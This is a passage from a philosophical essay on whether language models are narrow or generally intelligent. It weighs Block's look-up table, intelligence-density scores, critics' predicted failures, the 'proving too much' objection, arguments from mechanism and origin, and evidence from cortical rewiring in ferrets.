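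Maudlin's second argument is about evidence and doesn't depend on the table. People judge that a stranger is intelligent partly because they know that a human brain, without help from a phone, produced the stranger's answers. He compares this to looking at fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if many people have been making convincing fakes. In the same way, when judging whether language models are intelligent, it's relevant that engineers built them and that they never grew up or went to school.

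This seems right, and it's a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. But someone who suspects an apple is fake can check by cutting it open or planting the seeds. Similarly, the argument gives us reason to test language models harder, but it doesn't justify assuming they will fail.

### Intelligence density

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could exclude giant tables. A system would then be intelligent if it responded sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on the processing.

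Choi turns a condition of this kind into a score, called intelligence density:

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data. For the 100-word table, log₂ N is about 1,329. Each stored reply also takes about 1,329 bits, so C is about 1,329 × 10⁴⁰⁰ and the density is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

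A multiplication table for single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A table with 10,000 entries of about 14 bits each has a density of 0.0001. Choi estimates that the rules for long multiplication take about 800 bits, however long the numbers are. Their density for two n-digit numbers is therefore 6.6n/800, which is about 0.07 for eight-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit ones. A system "memorizes" if its description has to grow with the number of outputs, and "knows" a domain if a fixed description can produce an unlimited number of them.

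This explains what is wrong with the table more clearly than Block's "richness" does. But we can't use it to decide whether a system is narrow, because Choi classes multiplication algorithms, chess engines, language models and human brains all as "knowing". Specialised systems even tend to have higher densities than general ones, because a brain or a language model needs a long description to cover many domains.

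The score has little to do with range. Suppose a program repeats whatever the user types. Its description is very short, its possible outputs are unlimited, and one output doesn't help predict the next. The program therefore counts as knowing its domain under the formula, although repeating text is about as narrow as a task can be.

Classifying language models as "knowing" also needs more support. Their weights stay fixed while the number of texts they can produce keeps growing, but that doesn't guarantee correct answers as problems get longer. Only testing them on longer problems can show whether their answers stay correct.

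### Similar outputs from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus have made the most developed recent case against relying on behaviour. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing an approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so a machine that gives the same answers as a person may not have the abilities the person used.

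Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a classic 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from photographs without them. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. The three researchers say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning outside the trained task.

The warning about the pigeons is fair, but the example depends little on what was going on inside them. The birds had learned more than a list of photographs, since they succeeded with new ones. People consider the skill narrow because they don't expect it to carry over to other tasks, and the way to test that is to give the birds other tasks.

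The main evidence about language models comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi. Six models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, read text from the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and labelled each site reliable or unreliable. The team compared these labels with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites by explicit standards. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

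The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

The models could do much of this without reading an outlet's home page. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with only the web address. GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about each outlet.

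In a second experiment, 50 Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking and a group of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure to judge 27 Italian-language sites. Both groups chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at a site's home page and up to two articles, scored the site from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which people rarely chose, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

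People and agents did have different priorities, but the study doesn't fit the argument as neatly as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus suggest. They describe models that often reached the same classifications as human evaluators by different criteria. In the direct comparison, the classifications differed too, since the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people had called reliable. They also write that people often held back when the evidence was weak, while models remained confident, but the procedure Loru and colleagues describe collected scores and a yes-or-no verdict, not a level of confidence.

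The difference does not clearly favour the people either. Their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, while the agents caught every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers also look at ownership. They infer how the models reached their verdicts from keywords and rankings, which are indirect evidence. They also suggest, without testing it, that people ranked accuracy first because they were reasoning about content. The second experiment is also small, with one model and 27 sites.

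### When a difference in process means narrowness

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski asking of chatbots, "if it's not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?" His question leaves open whether language models could be both unlike people and general, as Block's Martians are. A different process is a sign of narrowness only if it limits what the system can do. A chess engine's process does limit it, because the engine can represent only chess positions.

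The news study could become such a test. If a model judges sites mainly by reputation, it should do badly with a site that started last week, or with a respected one that a new owner has turned to propaganda. A person who recognises the BBC's address also relies on reputation, but can still read an unfamiliar site and form an opinion of it. If a model couldn't, the difference in process would have revealed a real limit on what the model can do.

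Gu and colleagues' 2025 tests of medical AI, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite, come closer to showing such a limit. Models still gave accurate answers when key inputs were missing, and became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that can answer correctly without those inputs is probably using some other clue, and it will fail when that clue is absent. These results are much better evidence of a limit than the fact that the models were trained to predict text.

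Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, also connect the inner process to things a system might fail to do. They argue that wide ability without "depth" is only imitation, and that depth requires forming new categories, reconciling conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and staying consistent over time or explaining a change of mind. Someone could test a model for each of these. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* describes intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible", which is harder to test unless that state affects behaviour, for instance by making a system check a doubtful answer.

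Some differences in mechanism make no difference to behaviour. Block imagines a robot whose computer contains a complete description of someone's psychology and works out what that person would do in every situation. He thinks the robot is arguably unintelligent, though he admits his argument is incomplete. Even if he is right, the robot could do everything the person can, so being unintelligent in this way wouldn't make it narrow.

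### Checking the critics' predictions

Marcus made some of the most specific claims about failure in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), where he gave GPT-2 the start of a passage and let it continue. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly had someone from Athens speak fluent Greek, but it had someone from Mykonos speak Creole and someone from Hamburg speak English. When a prompt said that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it failed to conclude that Peter loves Susan. Its accuracy on a small benchmark Marcus had designed was about 20.6%.

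Marcus took these failures as evidence against a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. He replied that people understand many sentences they couldn't have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day. This shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but not that a system could predict perfectly without understanding. GPT-2 was also very far from predicting perfectly.

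Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus were describing the systems of early 2026, not making forecasts. But they trace the weaknesses to how language models work, so later language models should have them too. The same goes for Wang and Ji, who wrote that models can't originate categories and often contradict themselves in long conversations. This is how the main claims have fared:

| Claimed weakness | Relevant results | Outcome |
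|---|---|---|
| Simple counting and inference (2020) | GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and deduction in 2025 | No longer true |
| Forming new categories (2025) | GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into rules and invented a notation for them | Doubtful |
| Continuity over time (2025) | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories; later agents rely on notes | Partly true |
| Long tasks (2026) | Agents running Gemini 4 Argon beat Minecraft's final opponent in about 27 hours | Largely overtaken |
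| New situations without special tuning (2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on unfamiliar games, depending on the set-up | Overtaken for small games, unsettled for open-ended work |
| Persistent goals of their own (2026) | Chen and colleagues agree that models typically act only when a user starts a task | True in early 2026 |
| Reliability (2026) | GPT-5 got no points for avoiding made-up facts | True in 2025 |

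The 2020 claims held up worst. GPT-2's failures were real, but later models overcame them, even though they also began by learning to predict text. In fairness to Marcus, developers had by then added other kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering, so prediction alone may not have been enough. Still, the training objective was a poor guide to what the models would be unable to do.

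The claim that models depend on human "scaffolding" has held up better, although the word can mean several kinds of help. On the unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed software that preserved its earlier reasoning, but nobody told it the rules or corrected its mistakes. People still choose most of the models' tasks and often check the results.

Mathematics is the hardest case for the critics. By February 2026, language models had solved some of the open problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that some of these problems had stayed open because few people worked on them. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they added that the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. But obscurity can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Faisal reports, Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, or GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture,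 because mathematicians had known about both problems for decades.

The objection about recombination is harder to check, because human mathematicians also build most proofs from known techniques. To turn it into a prediction, the critics would have to say in advance what kind of theorem a recombining system could never prove. Their argument that a proof isn't evidence of ability outside mathematics is stronger.

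They also point to Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI automation would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check this. Even if he is right, the reason might be that companies were slow to adopt AI, not that the models were narrow.

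## The argument that the mechanism test proves too much

Some critics call language models narrow because they only predict text. One reply is that this argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that people are narrow, which is plainly false. A human brain could be described just as dismissively, as a mass of cells that only fire. The reply works well against some versions of the mechanism test but hardly at all against others.

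### How the objection works

Scott Alexander gives an everyday example in *Proving Too Much*, a Slate Star Codex post from 2013. Someone says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. Alexander answers that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's either, so by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot.

The person who made the argument can give up the premise that it's wrong to disbelieve in anything nobody can disprove, accept the unwelcome conclusion and stop disbelieving in Bigfoot, or name a relevant difference between the two cases. Deiseach, a commenter on the post, tried the last option, pointing out that people can test alleged Bigfoot hair and footprints, which isn't possible with God. If that is enough to disprove Bigfoot, Alexander's objection fails.

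In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi points out that the charge of proving too much can mean several things. If an argument's form is valid, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, a parallel argument with an absurd conclusion shows that one of the premises is false. If everyone accepts the premises, the parallel shows that the form is invalid. If the argument was only meant to give some support to its conclusion, the parallel shows that the support is inconclusive.

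Mizrahi infers that if the parallel argument has a false premise, the original must have one too, but this follows only if the two arguments share the false premise. For example, "Nobody can disprove Bigfoot" might be false even if every premise of the argument about God is true. Someone who names a relevant difference between the arguments is claiming that the false premise appears only in the parallel.

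An inconclusive argument can still provide some evidence, as another exchange under Alexander's post shows. A father says that his daughter's boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal, and she replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Eric Rall suggested that the father could reply that bad influences are presumably more common among criminals than in the general population, so a criminal record is still some evidence. A critic of language models could similarly argue that most machines built around a single function have been narrow. The brain would then be one exception to a rough generalisation, which would weaken the critic's case but not refute it.

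Even if the objection succeeds completely, it shows only that "it only predicts text" is a bad reason to call a model narrow, not that the model is general. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, quotes a distinction from the book *Good and Real* between invalidating an argument and countering it with evidence for the opposite conclusion. Evidence that the model is general has to come from what it can do and learn.

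Sceptics about language models use the same kind of objection. Some researchers took the success of neural networks at language tasks as a challenge to the theory that a grammar generates the sentences people use. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) replies that the same reasoning would apply to computer code, which certainly has a grammar. The objection works well here because the two cases are so similar.

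### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have published this objection to the word "narrow" under the name "proving too much". The numbered version here is a reconstruction from writers who came close:

1. If a system only does one thing, it is narrow.
2. A language model only predicts the next piece of text.
3. So a language model is narrow.
4. A brain only fires neurons, or only predicts what its senses will receive next.
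5. So, by step 1, a brain is narrow.
6. A brain is not narrow.
7. So either step 1 or step 4 is false.

The first three steps are the critic's argument, which is valid in form. Many critics leave out step 1 and go straight from "it only predicts text" to "it is narrow", which doesn't follow without that step. A critic can respond to the whole list by giving up step 1, by denying step 6 and saying that people are narrow too, or by denying step 4 and naming something a brain does besides firing neurons or predicting.

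Defenders of language models can also deny step 2, in which case they don't need the comparison with brains. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) accepts that engineers build and train models to predict the next token. But users want an appropriate token, not just any token, and he argues that prediction alone doesn't answer straightforward questions about a model's responses.

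Much of the trouble comes from the word "only". It could mean that the system does this one thing and nothing else. Step 1 is then true, but step 2 assumes what the critic is trying to prove, since the model also appears to translate, write programs and play chess. Or "only" could mean that the system does everything it does by means of this one thing. Steps 2 and 4 are then plausible, but there is no reason to believe step 1.

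Millière and Buckner call a closely related mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", in which a critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistical calculations or linear algebra, and concludes that it can't have some higher-level ability. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the similar example of a picture that is stored as 1s and 0s but can still show a red flower.

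### Four versions of the test

How strong the objection is depends on which sense of "mechanism" the critic has in mind.

| What the critic points to | Parallel claim about people | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Evolution favoured one result, reproduction | Strong |
| Basic operation | Brains only fire neurons | Very strong |
| Way of learning | Experience only adjusts connections between neurons | Strong, unless the critic's point is the amount of data |
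| Learned algorithm | No obvious parallel | Weak |

Alexander makes the fullest case about training objectives in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution gave people ways to learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these is constantly predicting the next sensation and adjusting the brain's connections when the prediction is wrong. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to predicting sensations.

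Someone working on a maths problem is carrying digits and doing operations in the right order, not thinking about reproduction or their next sensation. A monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. A single objective can therefore produce abilities, and even choices, that seem to have little to do with it.

The part about prediction is less secure than the part about evolution. In an earlier post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that prediction is all the brain does. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, describes a dispute over whether brain recordings show people predicting the next word. The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off too, because reproduction corresponds more closely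 to the companies' profits than to predicting tokens. But step 1 doesn't distinguish between these levels, so the critic would have to add that distinction and explain why it matters.

AlphaZero also had a single objective, and each of its networks played only one game. So a single objective can lead to either a narrow system or a broad one. The number of abilities that help to achieve the objective seems to matter more. Only skill at Go helps a network win at Go, but many abilities help a language model predict text from the web. For example, knowing physics would help it predict a physics professor's next answer in an interview transcript. A critic could revise step 1 to say that a system is narrow if its objective rewards only one ability. That test is sensible, but language models don't count as narrow under it.

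The argument from the basic operation is the weakest of the four. Engineers can build any digital computer out of copies of one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. If repeating one simple operation made a system narrow, every computer program would be narrow, including one that could do everything a person can, so this test can't distinguish language models from other programs.

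Some objections to how language models learn also apply to people. "It only adjusts numbers to fit its data" describes people fairly well, since much human learning consists of changes in the connections between neurons. But no child hears the "trillions of words" that critics say a model needs. Elisa Freschi argued similarly on Daily Nous that a baby can recognise a pattern, whereas a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. This difference is real, but it is more relevant to how efficiently a system learns than to how many things it can do afterwards.

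The objection does very little against arguments based on the algorithm a model has learned. In Block's view, his look-up table machine is unintelligent because it only retrieves replies that someone stored. A defender would have to say that people only do this too, and they plainly don't. Likewise, a chess engine is narrow because its procedures apply only to chess positions, and nothing similar is true of a brain. A critic who argues this way avoids proving too much, but has to show that a language model works like the table or the chess engine, which doesn't follow from the fact that it predicts text.

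### Alexander and Constantin on GPT-2

An early version of the argument appeared within days of GPT-2's announcement in February 2019. A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher which blends up the internet". Alexander said in an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019) that the same would have been true of the researcher's mother, though he had resisted the urge to say so.

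Alexander supported the joke by describing a series of increasingly careful plagiarists. The first copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. The second changes a few words, and the third also changes the sentence structure. The last keeps only the concept, which they understand well enough to express however they like, and nobody calls that plagiarism. Alexander thought that GPT-2 learned to write fantasy battles by distilling a huge number of them into a concept and building a new battle from it. He said people do this better, but "I don't think it's doing a different thing".

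The series is a good answer to anyone who thinks blending other people's writing can never amount to understanding it. If "pattern matcher" covers the whole series, it applies to people too and isn't much of a criticism. It is a serious criticism if it covers only the careless end, but the researcher would need evidence that GPT-2 belonged there. Alexander had little evidence that it belonged elsewhere, and his claim that people do the same thing is a guess about brains. The researcher's complaint that GPT-2's output was "slightly unappetizing" was a fair criticism of its quality.

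In her 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin reports that GPT-2's samples looked completely normal when she skimmed them, but that she found absurdities when she concentrated. GPT-2 named a unicorn for its distinctive horn, then gave it four horns in the next sentence. In GPT-2's *Lord of the Rings* scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws.

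This is evidence about how people read. For how they talk and write, Constantin relies on the economist Robin Hanson, who had graded student essays for eighteen years. Hanson thought the median student mostly learns which words tend to go together, and usually gets the wrong answer when a question requires the underlying idea. Constantin adds that the job applicants she had interviewed all seemed bright in conversation, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem.

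Her title claims more than this evidence supports. A person who is skimming can stop and concentrate, and whether someone is a general intelligence depends on what they can do, not on what they are doing at the moment. The essay is more useful for distinguishing effortless pattern recognition, which Constantin thought machine learning could match, from effortful attention and explicit reasoning, which she thought it generally could not. If she was right, that was a relevant difference between people and GPT-2, and a better one to cite than "it only predicts text" because it explained the mistakes she had found.

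That difference has since become much smaller, because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. The researchers gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf compare cases like this to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but can with pen and paper. So a model, like a person, can fail on a quick attempt at something it can do with more effort.

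### Judging people without looking inside

The best-known recent version of the argument is about evidence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that language models already have general intelligence. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they wrote that when assessing other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People judge each other by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues think people should judge machines the same way.

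Chen and colleagues sorted their evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two. In a separate study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Chen's summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

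As an objection to the mechanism test, the argument is that if nobody could credit a system with general intelligence without checking its inner process, nobody could credit their neighbours with it. People reasonably do, so checking isn't always necessary. This version has the big advantage of not needing any claim about what brains "only" do. However, checking could still be necessary for machines if there is a good reason to treat them differently from people.

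The argument also assumes that people have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that this is an important step, and that Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it. *Turing cycles*, a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title is yes in one sense and no in another. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they start from a definition based on the cognitive tasks people can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics say that some of those tasks require a body.

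### Whether only the human mind is a black box

Vannacci gives a reason for treating people and machines differently. Chen and colleagues compare them as if both were black boxes, but Vannacci calls this symmetry "fictitious" because only the model's mechanism is known. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) had already made a similar argument. It describes language models as a basic stimulus-response mechanism on a very large scale, and concludes that only "extraordinary evidence" could show that they have any cognitive processes.

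This is partly right. Researchers can read every weight in a model and rerun it on the same input as often as they like, which they can't do with a brain. It is also sensible not to assume an elaborate process when a simple one would explain the same behaviour.

But Vannacci's argument requires engineers to know much more about models than they do. They know the training objective and the basic operation, which are the two senses of "mechanism" that are least informative about what a model can do. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that efforts to understand the insides of models are still in their infancy. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study that found differences between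 three models, says that next-token prediction "explains a mechanism, not the finding". All three models predict tokens, so this can't explain why they behaved differently.

Some defenders of language models overstate their case. *The Chinese Room Problem With the 'LLMs only predict the next token'* (2025) calls both brains and models "completely opaque to us", which isn't true of either. Its main argument doesn't need this claim, because the brain would be a collection of neurons no matter how well we understood it.

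A thought experiment about neuroscience also raises a problem for Vannacci's argument. Suppose that in 2150 researchers can fully explain everything people do in terms of neurons and their connections, without mentioning understanding. It would be absurd to conclude that people had stopped being intelligent. So a mechanistic explanation doesn't rule out intelligence, and our current lack of one for people can't be what makes them intelligent.

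Vannacci could reply that people are a special case because the concept of intelligence comes from them. That would avoid the absurd conclusion about humans, but it wouldn't fix the standard for machines. Under that standard, behaviour is evidence only if the machine's known mechanism can't fully explain it. But a working computer's mechanism always explains its behaviour, whatever program it runs. Vannacci allows that a machine could in principle be generally intelligent, yet under this standard it seems nobody could ever have evidence that one was.

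The test goes wrong by treating two compatible explanations as rivals. A calculator's circuits fully account for every digit it displays, and it still does arithmetic, because the circuits are arranged to do it. Similarly, a language model could both predict tokens and work out the answer. Whether it works out the answer depends on what it learned.

### Where a system came from

Tim Maudlin has a better reason for treating people and machines differently. His comparison with fake fruit was meant to show that a system's origin is evidence about what it is. He describes judging someone intelligent as an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of everything we know. When we call other people intelligent, we partly mean that they produce their answers in ways "appropriately similar" to our own, and their human brains give us a good reason to think they do.

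Maudlin would take the same behaviour more seriously from a silicon-based alien than from a computer, so he isn't simply prejudiced in favour of biology. His reason is that the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer. Chen and colleagues also use the example of an alien, which talks to us by radio, to show that intelligence doesn't require a body. Maudlin could agree and still take the alien more seriously because of its history.

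A little probability shows how much this reply can do. Suppose we are choosing between two explanations of a system's good answers, general ability and skilled imitation:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(answers, given general ability) / P(answers, given imitation)

Before any test, the odds that a stranger has general ability might be 1,000 to 1 in favour, so we hardly need to test for it. For a new machine, the odds might be 1 to 10. A well-written essay wouldn't change those odds much, because a machine trained on millions of essays could probably imitate one. If the essay is twice as likely given general ability, the odds become 1 to 5. Success at an unfamiliar game with no instructions is harder to imitate. If that is fifty times as likely given general ability, the odds then become 10 to 1.

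These numbers are invented, but they show that Maudlin is right that a machine's origin lowers the starting odds and makes some kinds of behaviour weaker evidence than they would be from a person. So Chen and colleagues are wrong if they think the same conversation should always count equally. But enough evidence of the right kind can overcome low starting odds.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from a person could ever perform well enough for him to count it as intelligent on performance alone. He said no, and gave the look-up table as proof. His answer is reasonable, and applies to people too, if he meant that we should always weigh performance together with what else we know. But if he meant that no performance could ever be enough, the table doesn't prove it. The best explanation only has to be better than the realistic alternatives, and the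 table isn't one of them because nobody could build it.

### Differences that bear on breadth

Some critics go further and treat any difference from human thinking as a fault. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to assume that a model's solution isn't general if its strategy differs substantially from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. They sum up the view as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

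Their example is addition. A model that has learned a procedure for adding any two numbers can add, even if no person adds that way, but a model that has only memorised a table of sums can't. The relevant test is whether a model's method works on new sums, which distinguishes the two models without comparing them to people.

Millière and Rathkopf expect someone to object that human thought has to be the standard because it is the only undisputed example. They agree that research has to start there, but think that human abilities should guide the search rather than set the conditions for success. They also warn against including facts about brain tissue in the definition of an ability. If the definition of addition required neurons, we would know without any testing that no computer could add.

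A fair comparison also has to give people and models the same help. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across deeply nested clauses. The apparent difference in ability came from the test, which gave the people instructions, practice and feedback but gave the models none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had seen.

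None of this rules out relevant differences, and critics have proposed several. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models lack grounding, meaning that their words aren't connected to anything they have experienced. Such a difference matters to breadth if it predicts particular failures. In a discussion on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), one commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asks models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew good possums but often labeled the wrong parts, for example by putting "ear" on a foot. The commenter blamed a lack of experience with real animals. Another blamed the way developers join image systems to language models, and expected the problem to disappear within about three years.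 Repeating the test with better image systems that still have no experience of animals would show which explanation is right.

Others in the same discussion said that models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have seen and can't extrapolate beyond them. That distinction is hard to apply to a system that handles thousands of features at once. Suppose a new example has a 99% chance of falling within the range of past examples on any one feature. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. By that standard, nearly every new input requires extrapolation, so a model that handles new inputs well is extrapolating all the time. The critic who raised the point about interpolation conceded that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation.

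Leiter's own example was that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He said this is because models learn from written opinions, where judges often leave out their real reasons, such as their views on economic policy. This is a plausible account of something models miss, but people don't call law students narrow for missing the same thing.

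## Whether human breadth comes from one general mechanism

The same person can cook, follow an argument, recognise a face and learn chess. The brain might do all of this with a single general process or with many special-purpose ones. The evidence points to a mixture, though researchers disagree about the proportions.

### Modules and a common circuit

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of what a person knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. But Fodor argued that deciding what to believe can't be modular, because almost any fact might be relevant.

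John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, went further and compared the whole mind to a Swiss army knife. They argued that good food choices and good mate choices have almost nothing in common, so a learner with no built-in standards couldn't tell whether it had chosen well. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people check whether anyone has broken a rule. Most people do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers on cards, but they do much better when the task is to catch someone taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Tooby and Cosmides inferred that people have a special program for detecting cheats, though critics have explained the difference in other ways.

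The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed nearly the opposite in 1978. Because the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, looks so similar from one area to the next, he suggested that every area performs much the same operation and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* relied on a similar view in 2021, describing human, rat and insect brains as blobs of learning ability that the rest of the nervous system points at the world, with only a few genetically encoded programs. One of Alexander's reasons was that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger.

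The two views lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If areas have fixed jobs | If all areas share one learning process |
|---|---|---|
| An area receives input from a different sense early in life | It handles the input badly, or as if it came from the old sense | It learns to process the new sense |
| An area's usual input never arrives | It stays idle, or does its old job for another sense | It takes on whatever job its other connections supply |
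| An adult suffers brain damage | One ability disappears and others survive | The same, if learning has made the areas into specialists |

The last row shows why brain damage in adults is a poor test of how the cortex starts out, though such damage is still good evidence about how the adult brain works.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Striking evidence for a common circuit comes from ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) removed the normal input to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that relays sound to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual signals.

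In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferred angles sit together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed cells that were just as selective about angle, but its map was cruder. Such maps contain pinwheels, which are points around which the preferred angles rotate. The rewired cortex of four animals averaged 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets. The connections between cells in the rewired cortex were partly like those of visual cortex and partly like those of auditory cortex.

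A companion experiment tested whether the animals experienced these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced it as a sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left. When the researchers later destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped responding to these lights.

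Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people have read too much into them. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the map of angles. Auditory and visual cortex are also alike to begin with, since both receive signals from the same relay structure, amplify them, and sharpen them by having cells inhibit their neighbours. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is involved in planning and lacks these features. Mriganka Sur, who led the research, was also cautious, saying in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that input does not "write on a blank slate".

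Makin and Krakauer's explanation is partly compatible with Mountcastle's proposal. They think auditory cortex could handle vision because it performs a fairly general computation on whatever input it receives. Mountcastle proposed roughly the same thing for the whole cortex, while their explanation covers only the areas that first receive signals from the senses. The ferret results therefore support a common circuit in those areas but don't show whether the rest of the cortex shares it.

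### Visual cortex in blind people

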